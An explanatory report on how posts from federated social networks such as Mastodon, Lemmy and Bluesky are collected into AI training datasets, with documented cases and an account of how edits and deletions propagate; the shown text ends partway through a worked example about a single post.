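# Open Federated Social Networks as a Source of AI Training Data

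## What are open federated social networks, and how does their text become training data?

A federated social network consists of independently run servers that exchange posts through a shared protocol. A person with an account on one server can follow and reply to people on the others, much as customers of different email providers can write to each other. The best-known example is Mastodon, a Twitter-like service for short posts, whose users often call a server an "instance". Lemmy hosts Reddit-like discussion forums, and PeerTube hosts videos. All three use the ActivityPub protocol. A working group of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), the web's main standards body, developed it between 2014 and 2017. The servers that exchange posts through ActivityPub make up the fediverse. Bluesky, another Twitter-like service, uses the AT Protocol instead.

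These networks publish posts in a form that any machine can read and copy, usually without a login. A large language model, the type of AI behind chatbots, learns from a body of text called a training corpus. The corpus can contain trillions of words, and much of it comes from the public web. A public post on Mastodon or Bluesky can become a tiny part of such a corpus, and may do so without its author ever finding out.

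### How large the networks are

The fediverse figures below are October 2026 counts from FediDB's *Fediverse Software*, a directory of ActivityPub projects. Bluesky's account and post counts are for 2 December 2026 and come from bskycheck's *Bluesky statistics*, an independent counter. Bluesky's monthly user figure is an estimate for June 2026 by the analytics firm Similarweb and covers only the mobile app. Daring Fireball's *Bluesky’s Active User Base Is Shrinking* (2026) reproduced that estimate from TechCrunch.

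| Network | Servers | Accounts | Active in a month | Posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mastodon | 8,699 | 8.56 million | 672,000 | 1 billion |
| PeerTube | 1,563 | 594,000 | 37,100 | 2.57 million |
| Lemmy | 413 | 517,000 | 33,300 | 4.09 million |
| Whole fediverse | 41,100 | 13.9 million | 1.3 million | – |
| Bluesky | – | 48.0 million | 10.4 million | 3.48 billion |

The columns measure activity in different ways. For the fediverse, Ricci's *Are We Decentralized Yet?* uses the monthly activity that many but not all servers report. For the AT Protocol, it uses the public stream of events to count every account that did anything in the past 30 days, even if it only liked a post. Similarweb instead estimates how many people open an app. It put Bluesky's daily mobile users at around 3 million in July, while bskycheck's *Bluesky in numbers* (2026) found 1.1 million accounts active on 24 October,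 of which 456,526 posted. Much of that gap is probably people who read without leaving a public trace. The smaller number matters more for training data, because people who only read produce no text to collect.

Mastodon and Bluesky have both lost users. According to the blogger Matt Birchler, quoted in *Mastodon 5* (Tsai, 2026), Mastodon gained over 2 million active users in the month after Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022, fell to about 1.1 million by the next summer, spiked again that season, and has declined slowly since. Bluesky's app averaged 22.1 million monthly users in the last quarter of 2024 and 10.7 million in the second quarter of 2026, according to Similarweb figures reported in Slashdot's *Bluesky's Active User Base Shrinks 52% Over 18 Months*. The supply of text is still large. *Bluesky this week* (bskycheck, 2026) counted 24.1 million new posts from 1.3 million accounts in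 the week that ended on 1 November 2026.

### A post on the fediverse

Suppose that Ana has an account on one Mastodon server and Ben has an account on another. When Ben presses "follow" on Ana's profile, his server sends a request to Ana's inbox, the web address where her server accepts messages for her. Her server then adds Ben to her list of followers. Guy (2017) explains in *Social Web Protocols*, the W3C group's overview of its standards, that her server delivers each of her later posts to the inbox of every profile on this list.

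When Ana writes a public post, her server saves it in its own database and wraps it in what ActivityPub calls an activity, a short structured record of the event type ("Create"), author, time, addressees and text. Nian, Huang and Reed (2024), in *Building a Mastodon Compatible Java Server for ActivityPub*, describe how her server then delivers it. To find an inbox on another server, Ana's server looks up the reader's handle through WebFinger, a discovery protocol that returns the right addresses. It then sends the activity there over an ordinary web connection. If 500 of her followers share a server, one delivery can reach them all through a shared inbox, as described by Dublin Core, a metadata standards organisation.

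Ben's server converts the message into its own format and stores it. When Ben opens his home page, he reads this stored copy, so his app does not need to contact Ana's server. O'Reilly's *The ActivityPub Protocol* describes the same sequence of delivery, storage and retrieval. A post by someone with followers on 300 other servers therefore ends up in at least 301 databases, run by up to 301 different operators. Mastodon also sends a post to the server of anyone the author mentions in it, and reposts bring it to the servers of the reposter's followers. Edits and deletions travel as further messages along the same paths.

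No single server holds every post in the fediverse. The documentation of GoToSocial, another program for running a fediverse server, calls it "practically impossible" for any one server to have every post in a conversation. A server has posts from the accounts its users follow, posts addressed to those users, and any others it has fetched. Anyone who wants the whole fediverse has to combine the partial collections of thousands of servers.

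### A post on Bluesky, and on Nostr

The AT Protocol splits the work of a social network among several kinds of service, which *Looking AT the Blue Skies of Bluesky* (Balduf, Tyson and colleagues, 2024) describes. Each account has a repository, a signed store of all its public activity, including posts, likes, follows and even blocks. The repository is kept on a Personal Data Server (PDS), and the account has a permanent identifier that lets its owner move to another PDS without losing followers.

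When Ana posts on Bluesky, her app writes a new record into her repository, and her PDS broadcasts the change. A relay merges the changes from many PDSes into one public stream, called the firehose. An AppView reads the firehose, stores the post in a database, works out which thread it belongs to and how many likes it has, and sends the result to Ben's app, so Ana's PDS never contacts Ben's.

Anyone can subscribe to the firehose. Balduf and colleagues found that in 2024 it kept three days of events so that subscribers who lost their connection could catch up. Older material is also available, because a PDS gives an account's full repository to anyone who requests it, with no login. According to *Sync*, the part of the atproto specification that covers copying, the two mechanisms together "enable a complete, live-updated, and authenticated copy of network data". The protocol's designers wanted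 such copying to be possible. Custom feeds, of which Balduf and colleagues counted more than 40,000, and independent moderation services both need access to people's posts, and they get it through the same public interfaces that a collector of training data would use.

In practice one company, Bluesky Social PBC, still runs most of Bluesky, including the default PDSes, relay and AppView. Eurosky, an independent European host, had 37,955 accounts in October 2026 by bskycheck's count, or fewer than one in a thousand accounts. A collector can therefore get nearly everything through a single connection to the company's relay.

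Nostr, a smaller network, has neither home servers nor a central stream. Each user has a pair of cryptographic keys and signs every message with the private one. Docs.rs' *nips 0.0.36* contains a copy of the base specification, in which these signed messages, called "events", are the only kind of object. The user's app sends each event to one or more relays, which store it and forward it to anyone who has requested messages of that kind. According to nostrcg's *How Nostr Works*, relays do not coordinate with one another and keep events for different lengths of time. A collector has to query many relays and merge the results.

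### From web page to training corpus

Most of the text in a large training corpus comes from web crawls. A crawler is a program that downloads pages from a list of web addresses, collects the links in them, and repeats the process with the linked pages. AI companies run their own crawlers, and Common Crawl, a non-profit, publishes its crawls for anyone to use, in releases that each contain billions of pages. Each release records a page as it was when it was downloaded, so later edits or deletions do not change the copy in that release.

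A downloaded page is mostly code, menus, buttons and links, so the next step is to extract the text a person would want to read. This is harder for social media than for news articles. A page that shows one short post may contain more interface text than content. If the site builds the page by running a script in the visitor's browser, a crawler that does not run scripts may collect almost no text.

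Filters then discard most of what remains. A language classifier estimates each page's language, and the builders keep pages that score above a threshold for the languages they want. Some quality filters are simple rules, such as a minimum word count or a limit on repeated lines. Others are classifiers that score how closely a page resembles text the builders consider good, such as encyclopedia articles or textbooks. Either kind can remove a lot of casual conversation, but how much depends on the filter and on whether posts are collected one at a time or as whole threads.

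The builders also remove duplicates. Exact copies are easy to find. For near-copies, a common method treats each page as the set of all its overlapping sequences of, say, five words, and measures how far two such sets A and B overlap:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Two pages that share 90 sequences out of 110 distinct ones between them score 0.82. Comparing billions of pages pair by pair would take far too long, so the method, MinHash, estimates the score instead. A hash function assigns a number to every sequence, and the chance that the smallest number in A is also the smallest in B equals J(A, B). A program can estimate the overlap by repeating this with about a hundred different functions and counting the matches, which requires only a short list of numbers per page. Detecting overlap matters particularly for federated networks because the same text may appear at many addresses. Lemmy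 servers, for example, show forum posts from other servers on their own individual pages.

The text left after filtering becomes the corpus. Software splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model learns to predict each token from those before it. If the model gave probability *p* to the actual next token, its error on that token is −log *p*, which is 0.69 for a probability of one half and 4.6 for one in a hundred. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to lower the average error over the corpus. The finished model does not contain a stored copy of the corpus, but it can reproduce some passages word for word, especially those that appeared many times.

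After pretraining, the long first phase of training, developers fine-tune the model on much smaller and more carefully chosen material, such as examples of good answers. This material can include social media posts, for example posts labelled to teach a model to recognise insults. A post that no web crawler reached might still become training data if someone put it in a specialised dataset.

### Four ways to collect posts

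Crawling public web pages is the most general route, and it requires no knowledge of the protocols. The crawler treats a Mastodon profile or a Lemmy thread like any other page. The posts then go through all the steps above, with the same losses.

Reading the protocol's own data gives much cleaner text, already separated from the surrounding page and with its author, time and language attached. On the AT Protocol, this method can capture nearly the entire network. Balduf and colleagues downloaded 5.5 million repositories, containing 225 million posts, over ten days in April 2024, and recorded 279 million firehose events between 6 March and 30 April. By August 2025 the network had grown, and Chou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?*, collected about 1.6 billion posts from around 25 million accounts in thirteen days through public interfaces.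 Both were university research teams, and neither was training a language model on the results, but their work shows how much text a small group can gather. Filtering can remove most of that text. Chou and colleagues drew a random sample of accounts with 66 million posts and kept only English text without images, links, mentions or replies, which left 4.3 million posts, under 7 percent.

The fediverse has no equivalent of a full-network firehose, so researchers who want Mastodon posts usually query the programming interfaces of individual servers. Chou and colleagues describe one such project, by La Cava and Tagarelli, which took 100 posts from each of 508 servers, or about 50,000 in all. The project did not need more than that, so its total is not a good guide to how much a determined collector could get, but going from server to server still takes work.

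A collector can also run a server that joins the network and receives posts. Nian and colleagues wrote a working server, Moth, from scratch as a basis for student research. They did not need anyone's approval to join the network, and the obstacles they report were technical: field names that did not match between ActivityPub and Mastodon, and other servers that gave no reason when an exchange failed. Such a server receives the posts of every account its users follow, unless the other side has blocked it. Like any fediverse server, it receives only some of the network's posts, but these can include posts that a web crawler would never reach, because followers-only messages and messages to named recipients arrive through the same inboxes.

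The last route is to download a dataset that someone else has already made. This takes the least effort, and the networks' operators see no request. The copy is also the least likely to reflect later deletions. Under atproto's specification, anyone who mirrors repositories should pass on deletions within seconds or minutes, so static snapshots generally "should not be redistributed publicly in bulk form". This is only guidance, and the protocol has no mechanism to enforce it on files people have already downloaded.

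### How X and Reddit differ

On a centralised platform, one company controls access to the data. Twitter, now X, used to be the standard source of social media text for researchers. In 2023 it ended free access to most of its programming interface, began selling access in paid tiers, and for a time required a login to view anything on the site. Chou and colleagues cite that change as their reason for turning to Bluesky, which they chose over Mastodon because it had more active users. Reddit began charging heavy users of its interface in the same year, and in 2024 it signed licensing agreements with Google and OpenAI.

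Posts on those platforms are still used for AI training. Reddit has agreements to supply AI companies with text, and X's owner trains its own model, Grok, on public posts. But the companies have bargaining power, because they can set a price, attach conditions to a licence, and cut off a customer who breaks them. In the fediverse, that power is divided among some 41,000 servers, and any of them can refuse a request while others hold copies of the same posts. Bluesky Social PBC could close its own relay, but the PDSes would still provide repositories to anyone who asked, and someone else could run a replacement relay.

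## Which AI datasets and companies have collected their posts?

Collectors can copy posts from a federated network without a licence like those Reddit sells, so most leave no public record. The available evidence comes from released datasets, researchers' descriptions of their methods, a few company statements and one leak. It shows that many collections of posts exist, but there is much less evidence on whether anyone has trained a large language model on them.

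### Bluesky's own use of posts

On 15 November 2024, new terms of service took effect at X that let outside partners train AI on users' posts. The same day, Bluesky wrote, "We do not use any of your content to train generative AI," and said it had no intention of doing so. According to Engadget's *The suddenly hot Bluesky says it won’t train AI on your posts*, Bluesky also said it uses AI to sort posts for its human moderators and to choose posts for its Discover feed, but described neither as a generative system trained on user content. Bluesky's wording does not rule out training other kinds of model on users' posts, such as a spam classifier.

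EFF, an American digital rights group, noted that Bluesky's chief executive had ruled out licensing deals with AI companies, but that third parties could still easily collect the public stream of posts for training.

In March 2026 the company announced an AI product called Attie. *Bluesky Users Respond With Overwhelming Disgust to Platform's New AI* (Tangermann, 2026) describes it as a separate app that builds custom feeds from people's plain-language descriptions of what they want to see. People can also use it to build a whole alternative to the Bluesky app. Like other custom feeds, those made with Attie draw on public posts. But as described at its launch, Attie applies a model to posts and does not require training one on them. The 2024 promise was about training, so Attie does not in itself break it.

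Many users were angry anyway. In October 2026, the developer dame.is wrote in *On Attie, atproto, and AI* that Attie was still experimental after seven months. After its latest update, critics dug up posts from 2025 in which Bluesky had mocked other technology companies for adding AI features nobody wanted. The developer agreed that those posts looked hypocritical but thought people had overreacted.

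### A million Bluesky posts on Hugging Face

On 26 November 2024, eleven days after Bluesky's statement, Daniel van Strien announced a dataset of one million public Bluesky posts. He was a machine learning librarian at Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and datasets, and he published the dataset there. 404 Media, a technology news site, reported that he had collected the posts from the firehose for machine learning research. Each entry contained a post's text and metadata, details of any attached media, and the post's place in a chain of replies.

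Each entry also contained the author's permanent account identifier, called a decentralised identifier (DID). A DID looks meaningless, but anyone can use it to find the account's current name, so changing that name does not hide the author. Van Strien had published a tool for finding users in the set by their DIDs. 404 Media's reporter skimmed the first few hundred posts for the original story, *Someone made a dataset of one million Bluesky posts*, and found people arguing about politics and talking about concerts, along with a lot of adult content. The reporter thought the set probably also included posts their authors had since deleted.

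The dataset's description listed training and testing language models among its possible uses. It ruled out impersonating people, extracting personal information about them, and building automated posting systems for Bluesky, although anyone who has downloaded the file can ignore these limits.

Van Strien removed the posts that same evening, after 404 Media's story appeared and hundreds of people had objected. The blog post *A Spark of the Anti-AI Backlash (on Bluesky)* puts the removal within 12 hours of the announcement. He apologised, writing that he had wanted to support the development of tools for Bluesky but had violated "principles of transparency and consent in data collection". Some of the replies had been death threats. The blog post, written by someone who works in the field and thought van Strien's intentions were good, describes two groups noticed while looking through the critics'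 accounts: artists and writers who did not want AI trained on their work, and people who posted adult material and may have feared losing the ability to delete it. Together they made up only 10 to 20 percent of the critics, most of whom posted about everyday life.

Within 24 hours, other people had released new datasets, partly to provoke the critics. 404 Media's *Your Bluesky Posts Are Probably In A Bunch of Datasets Now*, published the following week, lists datasets of two million, eight million and 298 million posts, and counts at least six more on Hugging Face. The creator of the largest set left the posts' authors identifiable and used its description to answer imagined objections by telling people not to post. Bluesky's moderators suspended and then reinstated the account of the developer who made the two-million-post set. When a user asked Margaret Mitchell, Hugging Face's chief ethics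 scientist, about that set, she replied that she was trying to address as much as she could.

Users argued that the copies broke European data protection law. Neil Brown, a lawyer, told 404 Media that whether the law applies depends on how and where someone processes the data, but he rejected the idea that people's data becomes "fair game" once they make it public.

Six months before van Strien's release, a research team had published an even larger collection of 235 million posts, the complete histories of over four million users, or 81 percent of all accounts at the time. The team had anonymised the data and, unlike van Strien's first release, explained how people could ask to have their posts excluded. Anonymising protects authors less on an open network than elsewhere, since anyone who searches Bluesky for a distinctive sentence may find who wrote it.

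None of this coverage names a language model trained on these sets. A million posts would add little to a pretraining corpus. Even if every post reached Bluesky's limit of 300 characters, the set would contain 75 million tokens, at an average of four characters per token. That is one forty-thousandth of *Dolma* (2024), an open research corpus of three trillion tokens. Under the same assumptions, the set of 298 million posts would equal less than 1 percent of Dolma. Sets of this size are more useful for fine-tuning than for pretraining.

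### Maven's import

Five months earlier, a start-up called Maven had made a similar mistake on the fediverse. Maven was a new social network founded by Ken Stanley, who had led a team at OpenAI. It had no likes or follows, and used AI to decide which posts to show each user. In June 2024 Liaizon Wakest, a fediverse user, discovered that Maven had been copying posts from other networks without asking anyone. We Distribute covered the import in *Maven Imported 1.12 Million Fediverse Posts (Updated)*. The imported posts included some from Bluesky that had reached the fediverse through Bridgy Fed, a service that copies posts between the two networks.

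Maven apparently ran sentiment analysis, which estimates the mood of a text, on each imported post and added tags so that its system could relate posts to one another. Best of AI's *Maven Imported 1.12 Million Fediverse Posts* (2024), a summary of the We Distribute story, adds that private direct messages from Mastodon had appeared on Maven's public site. After the complaints, Maven's chief technology officer, Jimmy Secretan, paused the connection to the fediverse and announced that the company had deleted everything it had imported.

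The Maven case is good evidence that a company collected fediverse posts and processed them with AI. We Distribute describes Maven's model as training itself on the site's own data to recommend interesting content. That data may have included the imported posts, but there is no sign that Maven used them to build a language model that generates text.

### The list of sites that Meta allegedly scraped

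Meta collects web pages for AI training. Hays (2024), in *A new web crawler launched by Meta last month is quietly scraping*, reported that three firms that track web crawlers had identified a new one called Meta External Agent. Meta launched it in July 2024 to gather public text for its AI models, such as news articles and conversations in online discussion groups. Mastodon and Lemmy threads fit that description, but the crawler's existence does not show that it visited them.

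On 6 August 2025, Drop Site News' *LEAKED* published a leaked list of roughly 100,000 web addresses, which it described as the top part of some six million sites that Meta had scraped for AI training. The outlet obtained the list from whistleblowers, who told it the data came from a query run directly on a Meta database. Employees also told it that Meta's crawlers returned to the same sites for updates, ignored site owners' instructions to stay away, and kept content even after a site removed it. Meta spokesperson Andy Stone called the list "bogus."

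We Distribute's *Is Meta Scraping the Fediverse for AI?* searched the 1,659-page list for the names of fediverse software and found 46 matches for Mastodon, 6 for Lemmy and 46 for PeerTube. These counts are only a rough guide to the number of servers, because the search missed every server whose address does not mention its software and could have included sites about Mastodon that are not servers. Mastodon has more than five times as many servers as PeerTube, so their equal counts probably reflect how people name their sites more than what Meta wanted.

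More users could be affected than the matches suggest. We Distribute pointed out that a listed server may hold cached posts from people whose own servers are not on the list.

Outsiders have had little chance to test the list. Drop Site News reformatted it to protect its sources, which removed details that might have helped to authenticate it, and Meta denied the claim without explaining what the list was if not a record of scraping. We Distribute nevertheless answered the question in its headline with "almost definitely". Fediverse Report, a newsletter about these networks, was more cautious. It considered the list difficult to verify but scraping by Meta "certainly plausible", because the posts are public and the company has shown that it wants a great deal of data. That is a reasonable argument about what Meta would be willing and able to do, but it does not add to the evidence that the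 98 matched addresses are in Meta's training data.

### How much of a training corpus comes from these networks?

Open corpora allow a more direct check because anyone can examine the addresses of the pages they include. These corpora usually start from Common Crawl. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) explains that Common Crawl leaves out pages that require a login, and therefore much of social media. Most public pages on Mastodon, Lemmy and Bluesky do not require one.

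Common Crawl publishes a table of the 500 domains with the most pages in its latest crawl. In the December 2025 table, Blogspot ranks first with 19.4 million pages, or 0.89 percent of a crawl of about 2.2 billion. Wikipedia is second with 4.3 million. The last domain in the table has 77,909 pages, and no domain belonging to Bluesky, Mastodon, Lemmy, PeerTube or Misskey, a microblogging program popular in Japan, makes the list.

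Bluesky's main website uses a single domain, bsky.app, which must have had fewer than 77,909 pages in that crawl. Chou and colleagues had found about 1.6 billion Bluesky posts four months earlier, so Common Crawl captured less than one page for every 20,000 posts. A single crawl therefore contains very little of Bluesky's main site, even though one page can show a whole thread. Each monthly crawl takes a different sample of the web, so the share of posts captured over several years would be higher. Common Crawl also warns that its table understates the size of large sites, because its crawler obeys their restrictions and avoids overloading them.

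The same table shows almost nothing about the fediverse, because its pages are spread over some 41,000 servers, most with their own domains. If each server contributed 1,000 pages, the fediverse would supply 41 million pages, more than twice as many as Blogspot and nearly 2 percent of the crawl, yet no server would come close to the top 500. The true total could be far smaller, but the table cannot rule out one this large.

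Two older corpora are even less informative about the networks as they are now. Google's C4 comes from a single crawl in April 2019, before Bluesky existed and while Mastodon was still small. Search Engine Land's *Search the 15.7 million websites in Google’s C4 dataset* describes a Washington Post tool that a server's administrator can use to check whether C4 includes a site, one address at a time. The Common Crawl pages in the first version of *Dolma* date from 2020 to 2023, before Bluesky opened to everyone in 2024. Neither corpus records who wrote most of its text, so people can search for a website but not for an author.

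No one appears to have published a total for fediverse and Bluesky domains in Common Crawl, C4, Dolma or FineWeb, a newer corpus that Hugging Face built from Common Crawl's pages. The share of their posts in training corpora has not been measured, and outsiders cannot measure it in the private corpora of companies such as OpenAI, Google and Meta.

Somebody could do the counting cheaply, at least for Common Crawl. *Common Crawl × Hugging Face Storage Buckets*, by Van Strien (writing as davanstrien), shows that anyone can now count the pages from every domain in the April 2026 crawl in a few minutes, for a few cents, without downloading the crawl. Assembling a complete list of server addresses, including those of servers that have shut down, would be harder. Common Crawl also cautions that measuring its coverage of even one website is "a lot more complicated than you might think". A page count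 also wouldn't show how much of the text a corpus's filters kept.

### What researchers keep

University researchers account for most of the documented collections. One of the larger recent ones contains 1.14 billion Bluesky posts, which researchers recorded from the firehose between March and December 2025. Two papers about moderation seem to use this collection. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) compares posts that Bluesky's moderators had labelled, about 1 percent of the total, with similar unlabelled posts. The researchers found these by using an AI model to convert 40 million posts into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then looking for close matches. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) selects a few thousand posts to test how well AI models recognise harmful material. Both papers use AI models to process people's posts in order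 to study moderation, not to teach a model to write.

Other researchers have collected posts to model how people write. *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* (2025) uses BluePrint, a Bluesky dataset made for language models that imitate types of users. BluePrint's creators combined similar accounts into composite "users", so they did not need to build a profile of each author. The study used 20 replies from each of 59 composites, but for X and Reddit it used replies from individual people.

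Studies of political opinion tend to need those profiles. *PolitiSky24* (2025) collects the posting histories of Bluesky users who discuss American politics and labels each user's stance towards the main candidates in the 2024 presidential election. *Echoes in the Sky* (2026) covers many more people, with 38.5 million posts about Donald Trump by 1.36 million users, roughly 3 percent of everyone on Bluesky. All of those posts were public, but probably few of the users expected to be included in a database of political views.

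Some projects filter posts before storing them. *Paper Skygest* (2026) describes a service that recommends posts about academic research. Its software checks every new post on the firehose but stores only those that link to a paper or contain at least three keywords suggesting new academic work. It also tracks deletions and marks the deleted posts in its database.

Damie and Cyffers (2025) went further and stored no posts. For *Fedivertex*, they made 182 maps over 14 weeks of the relationships between servers on seven fediverse platforms, including Mastodon, Lemmy and PeerTube. In one of these maps, a link from one Mastodon server to another records how many of the first server's active users follow people on the second. They needed only metadata, which they combined by server so that the published data describes no individual user.

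They also collected it carefully. Their crawler identified itself, gave a contact address, waited 0.4 seconds between requests to the same server and followed each server's instructions to crawlers. It skipped anyone whose profile included the hashtag #NOBOT, an informal request on Mastodon for automated programs to stay away. Their institutes' legal department supervised the work. This approach suited their question, but a study of what people write could not have adopted all of it.

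Researchers who need the text can restrict who sees it. Indiana University's *Mastodon Archive* has been recording posts since August 2023, at first from two large servers and later from more than 50. By November 2024 it had reached 475 gigabytes compressed. The university asks people to apply for access and explain their purpose. *Collaborative Content Moderation in the Fediverse* (2025) also collected every available public post from 50 servers with a total of 2.4 million registered users.

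An earlier Mastodon dataset is the best-documented case of researchers failing to show restraint. *Mastodon Content Warnings* (2019), by Zignani, Quadri and colleagues, describes more than five million posts that the researchers downloaded from servers' public timelines. They labelled each post as appropriate or inappropriate according to whether its author had put a warning on it, and released the data for anyone to use. People on Mastodon objected to the method and the lack of consent. Harvard's Dataverse, the archive that hosted the dataset, had already removed it when administrators, scholars and users published *An Open Letter from the Mastodon Community* on 20 January 2020.

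The paper itself remained published for almost three more years. AAAI, which had published it, announced in its *Statement of Removal* (2022) that the collection and release of the data had violated terms of service and privacy law. The University of Milan's ethics committee had found a breach of European data protection rules because one figure in the paper showed a user's name and profile identifier. The committee also objected that the researchers had released the posts under CC0, a licence that gives up all rights in a work, when those rights belonged to the people who had written the posts.

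## What happens to collected copies when a post is edited or deleted?

When Harvard's Dataverse removed the Mastodon dataset, it stopped new downloads but could not erase copies people had already saved. Anyone who edits or deletes a post on a federated network faces the same problem on a smaller scale. ActivityPub, the AT Protocol and Nostr all have ways to announce an edit or deletion, but the announcement only helps if the service holding the copy is still connected and acts on it, and a training dataset is usually a file that nobody updates.

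### Updates, deletions and tombstones on the fediverse

When a user edits a post on Mastodon, their server sends out an ActivityPub "Update" message containing the new version. According to *Client to server interactions*, a checklist of the protocol's requirements, the receiving server must check that the sender is allowed to change the post. It then replaces its copy with the new version.

When a user deletes a post, their server sends a "Delete" message that identifies it. A server that receives the message should remove its copy and may leave a tombstone, a short record that something used to be there. redaktor's *Tombstone* reproduces the W3C's example, a photo album with one deleted picture. The tombstone records the picture's address, when it was deleted and that it was an image, but not what it showed.

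A server that notices a missing post may try to fetch it again, and a tombstone prevents this. Pleroma, another microblogging program, uses tombstones this way, according to *The Delete Activity And It's Misconceptions*, a developer's post on SocialHub, a forum for ActivityPub developers. The developer advises against showing tombstones to the public, since they confirm that a post once existed. The developer also argues that a remote server's copy is only a cache, and that "Delete" means "discard your cached copy". Before discarding it, the server should check the message's signature and confirm that the sender controls the post, because otherwise anyone could delete anyone else's posts.

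A remote server can also ignore the message, since according to the W3C standard, nothing in ActivityPub can force a server to delete a copy it has received. *hubzilla won't delete-activity-inbox on server 2 server communication*, a bug report that quotes the standard on this point, describes a post that stayed online on Hubzilla, another fediverse program, after its author deleted it on Mastodon. Other programs comply only in part. NodeBB, a program for running discussion forums, hides a remote post when a Delete message arrives but keeps the text so the forum's administrators can still read it. In *Reconciling ActivityPub Deletes with NodeBB deletion*, someone who works with the software calls this useful when people write hurtful things and then pretend they never did, but adds that most deletions are to fix typos.

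Sometimes the Delete message never reaches a server that has a copy of the post. Suppose Ben follows Ana, receives her post and then unfollows her. If Ana's server sends the Delete message only to her current followers, Ben's server will keep the post. Reposts make this harder, because Ben may have passed the post on to people Ana's server has never dealt with. A developer raised these cases on SocialHub in *Who should I send Delete activities to?* and hoped somebody would prove reliable deletion possible. The first person to reply said it is impossible, because anyone can fetch a public post anonymously and the author's server can't know who has a copy.

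Programs therefore differ in how widely they send these notices. According to that discussion, Mastodon typically notifies every server it knows about. Misskey notifies the author's followers, anyone who liked or reposted the post or was mentioned in it, and any relays, while Pleroma doesn't attempt to reach everyone. Notifying every known server can generate useless traffic. One participant complained that Mastodon servers were still sending thousands of account deletion notices an hour to inboxes that had been gone for more than three years. And if Ana's own server shuts down without warning, nobody can send the notice.

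Most collectors of training data are outside this system. A web crawler has no inbox, so Ana's server cannot send it a Delete message. The crawler can discover the deletion only if it visits the page again.

### How Bluesky announces a deletion

The AT Protocol's firehose broadcasts every change to a repository as a list of create, update or delete operations. A create or update includes the record's new content and a hash that identifies the version, while a delete includes only the record's location. AT Protocol's *Account lifecycles* explains that the designers left out the content to limit the spread of deleted posts. Someone who starts listening after a post went out therefore can't learn what it said from the delete event, but anyone who recorded the post can still look it up.

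A service that misses a deletion on atproto can catch up. Each set of changes refers to the one before it, so the service can detect a gap, download the account's whole repository, and compare it with its own records. Under the protocol's specification, it should treat any of its records that are missing from the repository as deleted. This is an advantage over the fediverse, where a server would have to check old posts one at a time.

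Whole accounts can also become unavailable. AT Protocol's *Accounts* defines four inactive states:

| State | Who causes it | Expected duration | What other services should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deactivated | The user | Temporary | Stop showing the content, but they may keep it |
| Suspended | A host or other service | Temporary | Stop showing the content, but they may keep it |
| Taken down | A host or other service | Long-term | Stop showing the content, and delete it if they choose |
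| Deleted | The user or host | Long-term | Stop showing the content and remove it |

People and companies often reverse deletions and takedowns, which gives services a reason not to erase data at once. After an account deletion, a service should stop distributing the posts immediately but may postpone permanent removal under its own policy. If an account's PDS goes offline, other services by default leave the account's status unchanged for some time, so that a technical fault does not make accounts disappear. An author who shuts down her own PDS therefore does not delete the copies on other services.

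The specification's rules on prompt deletion and bulk snapshots depend on other applications' cooperation. *Account lifecycles* acknowledges that deleted records "may still exist elsewhere" if another application took them in and does not follow the specification. In its *Terms of Service* (2025), Bluesky promises reasonable efforts to remove a deleted account's content from its own service and to notify others, but warns that complete deletion across the network "may not always be possible". Users who want another service to remove their posts have to contact it themselves. Bluesky's (2024) privacy policy, published that May, let the company retain information for backups and archiving, so its own copies can also last for a while.

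Bluesky requires developers whose services connect to its own to provide a way to delete content when a user requests it, and it can suspend their access to its infrastructure if they don't respond properly to known violations. That threat can deter a popular app, but it has little force against someone who silently records the public stream. The developer Jaz (2024) wrote in September 2024 that hundreds of services were reading Bluesky's main relay and that over 90 percent of them were feeds, bots and other tools that did not keep full copies of the network. A few dozen others might have kept full copies.

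On 13 August 2026, Bluesky (2026) announced that Jetstream, its simplified version of the firehose, now keeps a compressed archive of the whole network. Developers can replay the network's history or download a snapshot, so they no longer have to gather the repositories themselves as Balduf and colleagues did. Bluesky requires an access key only for the archive.

Bluesky maintains the archive, although offering such snapshots seems to go against the specification's advice. According to Bluesky's *Network Replay with Jetstream*, the server periodically rewrites the archive's files to remove deleted records, and anyone who mirrors the files should keep checking for new versions. Between rewrites, the files can still contain deleted posts. Developers who replay the archive receive creates, updates and deletes in order and must apply them all to reproduce the network's current state. A program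 that saves only the creates will keep posts that their authors have deleted.

Nostr has the weakest rules of the three, because it has no home server whose version of a post is authoritative. To remove a post, its author publishes a signed deletion request. Under *NIP-09 Event Deletion Request*, relays should then delete the post or stop publishing it, and apps should hide it or mark it as disowned. Relays should keep publishing the request indefinitely, because some apps may already have the post. *On deleting and editing notes*, from the maker of the Nostr app Nos, describes deletion as an expression of the user's intention rather than provable removal, and argues that apps need to tell people this.

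### Edits and earlier versions

Mastodon, which introduced editing in 2022, lets readers see earlier versions of an edited post in its history. Other Mastodon servers that received the original also keep a history. An author who wants the first version gone has to delete the whole post.

Bluesky's own app still had no editing in May 2026, but *Three Layers of Post Editing in atproto* (Nighthaven, 2026) described how other apps handled it. Some, such as deck.blue and Skeets, overwrote the post's record or inserted a note into its text. Bluesky's AppView kept only the latest version of an overwritten record, so Nighthaven warned that Bluesky would be unable to recover the earlier versions if it later introduced an edit history. Bluesky's readers would not be able to see those versions, but a collector who recorded the firehose before the edit would still have them.

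As of early December 2026, Bluesky had not released post editing. *A complete guide to Bluesky* (Suder, 2024, last updated August 2026) still listed it as planned. Morrisey (2026), in *Post editing is coming to Bluesky*, found the feature in the app's source code but no release date. The code lets users edit a post's text, image descriptions or language setting once, within five minutes of posting, if their account is at least seven days old. Readers would see a pencil icon on an edited post and could open the original, which the AppView would keep and supply to other apps on request.

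These limits apply to Bluesky's AppView, not to the protocol. A PDS will accept changes at any time, and the AppView ignores any that break its rules. Suppose Ana uses another app to correct a post an hour after writing it. Under the planned rules, a crawler that visits Bluesky's website would collect the old text, while someone who downloads her repository would get the corrected version. If she corrects it within the five minutes, most crawlers will collect only the new text, but anyone recording the firehose will already have the old text.

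### One post from Monday to Friday

Suppose that on Monday Ana writes on Mastodon that the town library closes at five on Saturdays. A crawler saves the page on Tuesday. On Wednesday she learns that the library closes at six and edits the post, and on Thursday she deletes it. Ben's server follows the protocol and receives every message. Carla's server also has the post but does not receive the Delete message. Someone then builds a training set from Tuesday's crawl.

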